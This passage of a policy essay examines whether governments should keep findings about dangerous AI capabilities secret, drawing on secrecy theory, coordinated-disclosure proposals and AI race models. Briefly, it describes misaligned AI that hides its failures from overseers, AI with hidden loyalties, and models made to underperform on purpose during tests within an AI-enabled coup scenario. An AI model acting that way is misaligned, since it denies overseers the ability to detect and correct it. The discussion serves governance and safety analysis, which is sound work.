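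Suppose, for example, that a company reports that its model can take over the pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients. The five officials who hear this might ask the company to withhold the model, or order hospitals to unplug the pumps. A hospital engineer might know that closing one network port would protect most of the pumps, but she won't offer this advice because she doesn't know anyone needs it. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law review article on state secrets, makes the general point that outsiders don't know what officials are planning and officials don't know what outsiders could have told them.

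Officials could answer that they can give the engineer a security clearance, and that a small group talks more frankly in private. Kokotajlo doubts that they would clear many experts, because each extra one might leak. Pozen accepts the point about frankness but thinks it justifies less secrecy than officials suppose. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and the justices still seem to deliberate well enough. To speak frankly, officials need what they say in a meeting to stay private, but they rarely need to hide that they are considering the question at all.

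Security clearances also don't help much with value judgments. Kokotajlo's examples include which side a powerful AI should take if the company and the government disagree, and whether to accept a slower, less capable system so that humans can monitor its reasoning. Technical experts can explain what each choice would involve, but they have no special authority to make it.

The usual ways of holding officials to account depend on somebody knowing what they have done. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, makes this point about elections and public opinion, since voters can't judge a performance they know nothing about. Pozen extends it to records requests and lawsuits, because a requester has to describe the record she wants and a plaintiff has to know what to sue over. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June order because it knew the order existed. Transformer's *We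 need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, as saying that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if the public and many experts have no idea what companies are building.

Many legitimate decisions do take people by surprise, though. Police don't announce raids, but a judge normally approves the warrant first, and the householder finds out when the police arrive and can complain afterwards. The objection to surprise is therefore strongest against decisions that are neither independently reviewed beforehand nor promptly explained afterwards.

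Lutnick lifted the June order after 18 days, so at least some government decisions about AI can be reversed quickly. A halt is among the more reversible things a government can do to a model, although the developer might lose its lead during a long one. A decision to go ahead can be harder to reverse. If a few officials privately agree that a model is safe enough to run its developer's research, and they are wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Kokotajlo argues that this is because some failures of *alignment* (getting an AI to have the goals its developers intended) produce a system that tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the failure. If that system is more capable than its overseers and has broad permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe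 is aligned.

The argument is considerably stronger against secret permissions and secret state AI projects than against secret halts. Unfortunately, people tend to notice halts more, because something stops working.

### How exclusive access could become lasting power

A decision may also be hard to reverse because of the power it gives to the people who made it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work through this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which was far beyond what existed when they wrote. They worry about AI workforces that obey a single leader, about AI systems with hidden loyalties, and about a few people having *exclusive access* to the strongest capabilities. Exclusive access is the closest of these to regulator-only knowledge, and it could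 come about as follows:

1. The number of leading AI projects falls. Training gets more expensive, the first company to automate its research pulls away from its rivals, or a government merges the projects for security reasons.
2. The leading project doesn't release its strongest hacking and weapons-design abilities, because they would be dangerous in public hands. It releases milder abilities late, and even a few months' delay creates a large gap once AI is speeding up its own development.
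3. Access narrows inside the project. Security rules restrict what employees can use, and AI replaces many of the researchers who needed access. A chief executive can still demand unrestricted use in the name of productivity, and a head of state can demand it in the name of national security.
4. The people who still have access conceal how capable the systems are. They might even have a model underperform on purpose when outsiders test it.
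5. They use their advantage. They could hack the military's autonomous weapons, build new ones in automated factories where no worker can blow the whistle, or get superhuman advice on winning elections and dismantling legal checks.

People could take each of the first three steps for respectable reasons, and someone would then have an opportunity they never set out to create.

When only regulators know that a dangerous capability exists, anyone with exclusive access to it faces less scrutiny, because people who don't know about the capability won't ask who is using it. Knowledge alone doesn't give officials that access. An official who reads that a model can break into military networks still can't break into one. An emergency would make the lack of scrutiny worse. Forethought expects that a war, a pandemic or political instability could lead heads of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency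 powers, with little oversight from legislators or the public.

Coups are rare in mature democracies, but Davidson and his co-authors think this is because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Machines that replaced soldiers would remove that protection unless someone had designed them to refuse illegal orders. One objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could cancel the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and the government, cannot be changed without the other side's consent, and that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along. The second point is plausible, but it is a guess about human motives that nobody can test in advance.

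Their proposed safeguards come in three groups:

- Rules for use. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant hidden loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should buy from several suppliers.
- Technical enforcement. Developers should test whether people can trick a model into breaking the rules, let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and build security that even their own senior executives can't get around.
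- More people with knowledge and authority. Companies should be open about what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and about who is using them and with how much computing power.

Forethought would prefer to make that information public, but accepts that publication is sometimes unsafe. In those cases, the information should go to a significant number of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The expert bodies should have enough access to check that the redactions are appropriate. Neither the state reporting laws nor the June executive order guarantees disclosure this broad.

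The proposals for sharing the capabilities themselves vary with the danger. Advanced hacking tools should go first to people who defend critical systems. Military capabilities should not spread widely, and several government bodies should oversee them. Strategic advice should be available to as many people as possible. A government should merge AI development into one project only if it needs to do so to reduce other risks, and any merged project should answer to legislative committees and courts. Davidson and his co-authors concede that merging could ease races and improve security, so their objection to state AI projects is only a strong presumption.

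### What Kokotajlo would make public

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would set off an intense race, and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. He gives three reasons for changing his mind. First, he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Second, he had been thinking of openness as all or nothing. Third, he had assumed that the way to prevent abuse of power was to make sure good people built AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted.

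His compromise separates the model's weights, which anyone would need to run a copy, from information about what the model can do and how its developer is handling it. Terrorists should not get the weights. The public should know what the latest systems are capable of and be able to watch and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists should be able to study the latest models. He suggests that companies commit to the following, or that governments require it:

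- Once a model reaches a set score on chosen tests, the company publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company uses internally.
- The company publishes a *safety case*, an argument for why it isn't endangering the public, keeps it up to date and invites comments.
- Employees may criticise the safety case in public without asking the company first.

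He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety cases. He says he isn't confident in the overall argument and is even less confident in these particular policies.

Some commenters were unconvinced. One argued that this much disclosure would show rivals which research directions worked and help them attract investment, which is a serious drawback if Kokotajlo is wrong about how hard they are already racing. Another objected that publicity wouldn't spread power at all, because power belongs to whoever chooses the goals of the most powerful AI. If the developers tell the president, this commenter argued, that power just passes to the president.

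The objection about power seems partly right. Kokotajlo says the same tiny group would still make the decisions, although many more people would join the discussion. Public critics can embarrass a government into changing course, but they can't veto its decisions. Forethought's proposals to divide authority, such as independent company boards and contracts that let either side veto a dangerous deployment, are therefore a useful addition to the compromise.

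### Secrets that a democracy can debate

Kokotajlo's compromise is practical, but it raises the older philosophical question of whether a democratic government can rightly keep any secrets from its citizens.

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim*, the general rule behind it, couldn't be made public. Officials could announce the rule "When a model puts hospitals in danger, we will order its developer to withdraw it at once and explain afterwards," and it would still work. But the rule "When a finding would embarrass us, we will withhold it until after the election" would fail if they announced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test only identifies wrongs, so passing it doesn't prove that a policy is just. It also notes that the test may leave room for actual secrecy, because it applies to the maxim and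 not to the action itself.

The obvious weakness of the test is that officials would judge in private whether their own policies could survive publicity. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the best way to get policies that could survive publicity is to make it more likely that they will be made public.

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, treated this as a question about institutions in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*. Citizens may want policies that only work in secret, but officials can't ask them to approve a particular secret without revealing it. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes Thompson's solution as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public debates which kinds of secrets the government keeps, and why, without seeing their contents. For instance, Congress could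 openly debate a law that let the Commerce Department withhold the details of a jailbreak for 90 days, and people could judge the law without seeing a jailbreak.

By this standard, the White House could keep its testing benchmarks classified but would have to publish the framework of rules around them, because people would need to read it to debate the secrecy.

Pozen built on this work by distinguishing deep secrets from shallow ones. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders can't learn about it, check it or influence it. It is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, and he places them by asking how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they find out.

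Pozen does give deep secrecy a fair hearing. If the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered a new virus and didn't yet know how dangerous it was, even a vague announcement might cause panic and stigmatise the first patients, and silence would look wise if the virus turned out to be harmless. A dangerous-capability finding could easily be like this in its first few days. Pozen replies that the CDC is expert in viruses but has no special expertise in weighing panic against people's chance to protect themselves. If it told nobody, including the White House and Congress, it would be making that decision alone. A government office that is very good at measuring whether a model can hack would likewise have no special expertise in making that decision.

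### Three AI decisions on Pozen's scale

Consider three imaginary decisions:

- *The hospital order.* The health department publicly tells hospitals to disconnect certain machines by the weekend because an AI model can take them over. It doesn't name the model or describe the method.
- *The quiet halt.* The Commerce Department privately orders a company to stop using an unreleased model in-house. The next day it briefs senior members of both parties on two congressional committees. It tells nobody else.
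- *The private deal.* A company reports that its internal model can do most of its research staff's work. The president and three advisers agree to let it continue in return for first use of the results, and they tell no other department.

| Pozen's question | The hospital order | The quiet halt | The private deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people know? | Millions | Perhaps a few dozen | Four in government, plus some people at the company |
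| What sorts of people? | Officials, hospital staff, legislators, reporters | One department, legislators from both parties, the company | The president's inner circle and company leaders |
| How much do they know? | The danger and the remedy, without the method | Legislators know the finding; the public doesn't know there is an order | Outsiders don't know that there is anything to ask about |
| When do they find out? | Before the deadline | Legislators a day later, the public perhaps never | Perhaps years later |
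| Result | Shallow | In between | Deep |

The private deal is a deep secret even though everybody knows that the White House talks to AI companies. Pozen asks whether the facts people already have give them meaningful notice of the hidden one. Knowing that officials meet AI executives wouldn't lead anyone to suspect that the president had obtained first use of an automated research staff. Pozen faced the same question with the atomic bomb, since Americans knew that their government was developing weapons but hardly anyone could have anticipated a nuclear one.

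Officials could easily make the quiet halt a shallower secret. Commerce could announce that it had halted an unreleased frontier model and name the law it had used, without mentioning the weakness. Pozen favours such disclosure rules. When even that is too risky, he would have officials consult Congress, or other agencies if they can't consult Congress, and at the very least a wider range of people inside their own agency. He also lists conditions that make hiding a policy's existence less objectionable: officials have clear legal authority, there is a crisis, their aims are narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would be very harmful, and they admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. The quiet halt could meet all of these conditions. The private deal's aims are plainly not narrow and uncontroversial, and four people who gain from the deal have little reason to admit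 it quickly.

The legal scholar Condon warns that even shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct. The June order became a shallow secret within hours because Anthropic announced it, but its legal basis remained doubtful. The reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos was a much deeper secret until Semafor published it, since even Anthropic said that nobody had raised it with the company.

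### Worse decisions, illegitimate decisions and power that lasts

Critics of secrecy often treat several different complaints as one. Suppose confidential reports suggest that foreign spies are about to steal the models of the three leading AI companies, and a few officials respond by secretly moving the companies into one guarded facility.

The officials may have made a worse decision than a larger group would have. Perhaps a security engineer could have protected the models where they were. If so, the officials needed more kinds of expertise, which they could have got without telling the public anything. This complaint also applies only where closed groups perform badly.

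Even a good decision may be one that the officials had no right to take. Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues in the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) that necessity alone can't give them that right. Defenders of secrecy usually say that accountability gives way once a threat is severe enough. She replies that each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold, until very little of the principle remains. The British government used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner warned that if this continued, requests for important minutes would always count as exceptional.

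Mokrosinska allows that a secret decision can be *vindicated*, meaning that the community has no reason to regret it in hindsight. But vindication doesn't justify the decision after the fact. Her argument may prove too much, since officials have to apply every legal limit to cases its drafters didn't foresee, and many limits still hold. It does show why a good result is an incomplete defense. If the spies were real and the move stopped them, citizens could be glad of the result and still object that nobody with authority to approve the move had been asked.

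Finally, even if the officials were right about the spies and had Congress's secret approval, they could still have created a lasting danger. Suppose the threat passes after a year and the government publishes everything. Experts can then judge whether the move was sensible, and voters can judge the people who ordered it. But the chips, the staff and the strongest models are still in the facility, and whoever runs it has had a year of exclusive access in which to become difficult to remove. Publication by then is too late to do much about this, so limits on who may use the models, for what and for how long would have had to apply from the first day.

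## The case for speed and discretion

Suppose a company tells the Commerce Department on a Friday evening that its newest model can take over the control systems of city waterworks. Congress has gone home for the weekend. The officials on duty want to halt the model, warn the utilities and say nothing in public for a few weeks. They could defend this plan in four ways:

- *Speed.* One official can order a halt tonight, and a committee can't.
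- *Harm from disclosure.* If the news gets out, people will empty the shops of bottled water, criminals will start probing waterworks, and rival developers will learn that such a model is possible.
- *Candour.* The company reported the finding because it trusted the department to keep quiet. If the department talks, the company may report less next time, or not run the test.
- *A head start.* The utilities need time to repair their systems before attackers hear of the weakness.

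The speed argument does not support secrecy, and the other three arguments support keeping different things secret for different lengths of time. People on both sides tend to conflate the four.

| Argument | Does it support acting fast? | What does it support keeping secret? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes | Nothing, since an official can act fast in public | – |
| Harm from disclosure | Only if delay makes a leak likelier | The method of attack, and sometimes the fact that the capability exists | Until there is a fix, or until rivals have the capability anyway |
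| Candour | No | The company's report and its trade secrets, but not what the government decides | Perhaps for good |
| Head start | Yes | The weakness, from everyone except those who can repair it | Until they have repaired it |

The head-start argument works only if many water engineers learn of the finding, so it gives little support to officials who want to keep the finding to themselves. The argument from harm applies most widely, and bank supervisors make a version of it about runs on weak banks. Whether publicity helps imitators is an empirical question.

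### Hamilton and Locke on acting quickly

The classic argument for speed dates from March 1788, when New York was debating whether to ratify the US Constitution. Some people wanted any chief executive to share power with a council. Alexander Hamilton replied in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one man than to any larger number. He argued that a divided executive might stall in an emergency and that nothing would be gained by dividing it. In legislatures, however, he thought a quick decision was "oftener an evil than a benefit" because disagreement makes members deliberate and restrains the majority.

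Hamilton includes secrecy in his list but says little about it, and he spends much more of the essay on blame. He argues that when several people share a decision, each can claim that the others overruled him, and the public can't tell whom to punish. He thinks a single executive is safer because people can watch him more closely. He considers a small council more dangerous than one man, since a dozen people can easily combine behind an artful leader.

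His argument doesn't support telling only regulators. He considers a single decision-maker safe because the public can see what that person decides. A few officials and company executives who share a secret finding look more like the council he warned about.

A century earlier, John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) had defended a broader power called *prerogative*, which lets a ruler do what he judges best for the community where the law is silent, "and sometimes even against it". Locke argued that lawmakers aren't always in session, are usually too numerous to move quickly, and can't foresee every emergency. In his example, somebody may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, though a rigid reading of the law would forbid it.

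Pulling down a house to stop a fire is a public act. The owner knows what happened, and the neighbours can judge whether the fire was coming that way. Locke's justification depends on this visibility, because he describes prerogative as something the people permit and acquiesce in while it does them good, and they can't acquiesce in something they have never heard of. He also saw a danger in rulers who use the power well, because people let them enlarge it and worse successors then claim the enlarged power as a right.

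Stephen Holmes (*In Case of Emergency*, 2009) doubts that speed requires discretion. He points out that emergency manuals are full of rules written in advance, such as telling airline passengers to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children. A rule like this saves time because nobody has to work out what to do while the cabin loses pressure.

Defenders of discretion can reply, with Locke, that this works only for emergencies somebody foresaw, and a new AI capability may not be one of them. That is a fair objection to choosing remedies in advance, but it is less convincing about procedure, because officials can decide whom to call, which law to use and when to tell Congress before they know what the model will do.

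### Warning the defenders first

Computer security has relied on the head-start argument for decades. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the flaw is made public afterwards. After interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted this practice to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. *Dual-use* capabilities are ones that people can use for harm as well as good. In their scheme, *finders* report the capabilities they discover to a *coordinator*, who sends the important reports to the right *defenders*, the people who can act on them. The scheme aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

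One of their worked examples is close to the waterworks case:

1. Partway through training a model, a company finds that it can detect and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.
2. The company reports this to a coordinator inside the federal government.
3. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads a working group on cyber threats.
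4. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the company tightens security around the model and limits how it will deploy it.
5. The agencies responsible for each sector of critical infrastructure work with the company, using the model itself to find flaws so that operators can patch them. Policymakers also require AI developers to guard better against theft.
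6. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks. The effect is minimal because operators have already patched the major flaws.

O'Brien and his co-authors chose this ending, which requires that patches exist, that the hostile state take a year, and that operators install the patches in that time. Their other example is an open-source tool that becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Anyone can download such a tool, so defenders get much less of a head start, and governments have to track progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

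In the cyber example, nobody ever informs the public. Ordinary vulnerability disclosure usually has a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is ready. The deadline prevents a slow company from using secrecy to delay a fix. An AI version without a deadline could let officials extend the head start for as long as they liked.

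O'Brien and colleagues give a condition that could make much of the secrecy unnecessary. They say defenders have time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic has relied on the second. It has said openly that Mythos is very good at exploiting software flaws, but has given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which can use it to repair their own systems. This works until somebody steals the model or trains an equivalent, so it buys time, as secrecy does, but without hiding the problem from legislators.

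### Getting companies to report

O'Brien and his co-authors also found that companies and outside testers have reasons to keep findings from the government. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets or damage their reputations. A tester who gets a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons might be committing a crime by receiving the answer.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that a company may not want to report unless its competitors do too, and that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. They propose several remedies:

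- *Differential disclosure.* Different recipients get different information. Only governments learn how a company trains its models and what it is training next.
- *Anonymised reports.* Other developers and outside experts may see a report without the company's name. Governments see the name.
- *Reciprocity.* A developer receives other companies' safety information only if it contributes its own.
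- *Safe harbours.* The law protects companies from liability arising from what they report, and punishes deliberate or negligent misreporting.

The scheme shares evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society, so a finding about waterworks would reach more people than the model's training methods would. Several people behind the proposal worked at Google DeepMind, and presumably they took trade secrets seriously. If they are right about what companies mainly need to protect, the candour argument justifies much less confidentiality than the state reporting laws provide.

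Kolt and colleagues warn that the intended recipients might misuse the information. They want government recipients to have good security, technical competence, the authority to act, and independence. Few real offices would score well on all four. California's emergency office has no authority to stop a model, and CAISI's informal channel to the White House has raised doubts about its independence.

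Governments have adopted parts of both proposals. In 2024, the federal government was collecting some test results under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their reporting laws. Under the June 2026 executive order, defenders of critical infrastructure can get early access to a model, but only for cyber capabilities and only if the developer agrees.

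The coordinator is the weak point. In California, the finding in the worked example could go no further than the few staff cleared to read internal-use summaries. O'Brien and his co-authors wanted Congress to create one federal office to act as coordinator for every kind of danger. They estimated that it would cost about $8 million a year, with 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is far less than the cost of almost any emergency it might help prevent.

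They considered several places to house the office, including CISA. One advantage they listed for CISA was the option of exempting advisory groups from federal rules, so that working groups could meet in private. Privacy makes sense when a meeting is about an unpatched flaw, but less so when it is about whether a company may keep using a dangerous model.

### The defence of an unpublished test

In August 2026, Reed Albergotti defended the White House framework for testing models in Semafor, arguing that people shouldn't fear that the government was hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He accepted that nobody would approve medicines or test cars by a secret method, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence. But he thought there was little prospect of certifying any AI model as safe. He compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades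 of regulation and scientific progress. For now, he saw the framework's real purpose as giving the government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

Albergotti is probably right that officials have no reliable safety certificate to hide. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would do little harm. If the tests reveal useful ways to attack computers, that is a reason to classify the results and the benchmarks, and the administration had already classified the benchmarks separately. The comparison with aeroplanes also helps the critics somewhat, because in the Air Commerce Act of 1926 Congress told the secretary of commerce to investigate air accidents and make their causes public.

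Albergotti's head start also differs from the one O'Brien and his co-authors want, which would let waterworks repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. A government that hopes to use the same flaw against an adversary has a reason not to tell the waterworks, since a patch would soon reach the adversary too. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the classified threshold, and the agency both helps to fix flaws and exploits them. Officials who invoke a head start should therefore have to say whether it is meant to help defenders make repairs or to let the government exploit the flaw itself.

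### Whether politics can restrain a secret decision

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the most ambitious modern case for executive discretion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). The book opens by observing that in national emergencies "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer". Louis Fisher, in *Presumptive Validity of Executive Emergency Action?* (2007), accepts that as a largely accurate description. Posner and Vermeule also think it is broadly how things should work. They argue that judges should uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it, because judges have less information than the executive and move more slowly.

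The book responds to three common objections: that frightened officials overreact, that minorities bear the costs, and that emergency powers only ever grow. Aziz Huq, a critic who reviewed it for the Brennan Center, called its answers cogent but expected many readers to come away queasy.

*The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that law does little to restrain a modern president, but that elections and public opinion do a great deal. It treats these political restraints as a reason not to be more worried about executive power. It calls the most extreme fear of that power "tyrannophobia", according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

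Critics have challenged both parts of this claim. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) opens with the 2008 financial crisis, when the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve still had to win over sceptical congressional leaders. A review in Law & Liberty notes that in polls over two decades, large majorities wanted presidents to seek approval before going to war, but presidents started several limited wars without it.

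For confidential AI findings, though, there is a more basic difficulty. Public politics can't punish a decision that the public never learns of.

One reply is that presidents expect to be found out. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) list presidential deceptions that came to light, such as Eisenhower's denial that American spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union. Exposure damages a president's credibility and makes his next goals harder to reach, which must deter some abuse. But the list can only include deceptions that were discovered, and Posner and Vermeule concede that some presidents got away with theirs for a while. Even a temporary deception could last long enough for a president to carry out a decision about AI that is hard to reverse.

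Their better reply is that a well-meaning president should *want* to give up some secrecy. Voters can't easily tell a good president from a bad one, because the bad one says the same things. They may withhold powers they would gladly give to a president they could trust. To get those powers, a good president has to do something that would hurt a bad one, such as appointing members of the other party, setting up an independent commission or making decisions more openly. Franklin Roosevelt brought two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, into his cabinet. They had inside information and could have blown the whistle if his war strategy had departed too far from the public interest.

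A president with a secret waterworks finding could copy this by giving a respected opponent full access to the evidence and permission to object in public. The president would then have less control over policy, as Posner and Vermeule acknowledge. A review from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that Stimson and Knox weren't much of a check because they already favoured intervention in Europe, and that a sincere leader can still be badly wrong. Both points are reasons to pick an opponent who actually disagrees with the president and understands the technology.

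Rahul Sagar, the political theorist who had earlier written about elections and secrecy, doubts that any such overseer can fully solve the problem. The argument of his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge whether officials are keeping a secret for good reasons, an overseer has to see it.
2. If officials choose what to show, the overseer depends on the people under scrutiny.
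3. If the overseer can see everything, the public still can't tell whether the overseer is doing a good job, because that work is secret too.
4. Adding more overseers makes leaks more likely, including leaks for partisan advantage.

Judges face this problem too, because they often lack the expertise to second-guess a claim that disclosure would be dangerous. Sagar concludes that democracies end up relying on unauthorised disclosures by insiders. This troubles him because nobody elects leakers or the reporters they talk to, and some leakers have private motives. When one unnamed person told a reporter that a Chinese group might have gained access to Mythos, the public heard the claim but had no way to judge that person's motives or evidence.

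Sagar gives defenders of discretion a good answer to the claim that a few legislators with security clearances would make secret decisions accountable to the public. Those legislators can still catch mistakes, though. AI findings may also be easier to check than the intelligence reports that writers on state secrecy usually discuss. A legislator can ask a second laboratory to repeat the test on the waterworks model, but she can't recruit a source of her own to confirm what the CIA's source said.

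## Does publishing dangerous capabilities speed up races and proliferation?

Officials who keep a finding secret usually assume that publishing it would help the wrong people. Rival developers might hurry to match the model and feed a *race*, in which developers or states cut safety to arrive first. Attackers might acquire the same ability, which is *proliferation*. How likely either is depends on what somebody publishes. A company whose unreleased model can hack could announce any of these:

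- *That it is possible.* "An AI model can now break into a hospital's network without human help."
- *How well it works.* "It succeeds in seven attempts out of ten, at about $200 an attempt."
- *How we did it.* "We trained it on these data, and these instructions bring out the ability."
- *Who is ahead.* "No other company's model gets past the first step."

| What the announcement reveals | Who gains | What withholding it costs |
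|---|---|---|
| That it is possible | Defenders and voters learn that there is a problem; rivals and attackers learn that the effort can pay off | Nobody outside can prepare or object |
| How well it works | Defenders can judge the urgency and voters the government's response; rivals get a target and attackers learn whether the tool is worth having | People overestimate or underestimate the danger |
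| How the company did it | Mostly rivals and attackers; also researchers who want to check the result | Outsiders can't repeat the work, and safety methods don't spread |
| Who is ahead | Mostly rivals; voters learn whose decisions matter, and attackers learn whose model to steal | Rivals guess, and can't check each other's promises to slow down |

Voters seldom need to know the method behind a dangerous capability. Kokotajlo's compromise, which publishes what a model can do but keeps its weights secure, relies on this. But capabilities and methods can't always be separated cleanly. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that testers often need special techniques to draw out a dangerous ability, and that sharing those techniques could help people misuse a model. It can therefore be safe to publish a test's score but not the techniques used to get it.

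Some methods may be worth sharing even with an adversary. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states publish their alignment methods and keep their capabilities closed. It argues that if the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers from a model, publishing it makes everyone's systems safer without helping anyone train a bigger model. The essay's claim that this "costs nothing strategically" is too strong because, as it concedes, one of the main alignment methods, training a model on human ratings of its answers, also makes the model more capable. But the argument is plausible for monitoring tools, and a government that classified those would take on the burdens of secrecy for little benefit.

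### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

The theoretical case against telling rivals who is ahead comes largely from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model works like this:

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
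3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The letter *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

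The parameter µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, so when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by being reckless.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by dropping just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up holds back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so *s* can be at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

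With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3, and its expected payoff would be higher than the 0.25 from letting the leader win. The leader would therefore lose the race if it were that cautious. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.1, and the probability of disaster would be 0.9.

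When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it can't react to the size of the gap. In a race between *n* teams it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is lower. For two teams with enmity of 0.5, this comes to *x*/1.5. A lead of 0.2 now means different things in different races:

- If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 0.4. Publishing the capabilities would raise the risk to 0.6.
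- If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 0.8. Publishing would *lower* the risk to 0.6.

In private, a strong team feels secure and a weak one takes chances. Publicity frightens a strong leader with a close rival and reassures a weak leader whose rival is weaker still. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might draw, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

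| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors summarise their result as "the more teams know", the greater the danger. That holds when the alternative is complete ignorance, in which a team doesn't even know its own capability. But a company with a test result to report already knows something about its own capability, and no secrecy rule can change that. Officials can therefore choose only between the last two columns, private and public knowledge, and publicity helps in some rows and hurts in others. Later in the paper, Armstrong and his co-authors find that sharing capabilities can be safer when enmity and µ are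 both low.

An announcement might also bring new competitors into the race. With enmity of 0.5, µ of 1 and public information, adding a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%. This may be the better argument for keeping quiet, especially about whether a capability is possible, since people who weren't already trying to build it learn the most from knowing that it is.

### What changes when luck matters

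In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and each has a performance *k*, again its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. At *m* = 0 the winner is a coin toss. At *m* = 1, a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time, at *m* = 6 it wins 77% of the time, and as *m* grows without limit the race becomes the one that Armstrong and his co-authors described.

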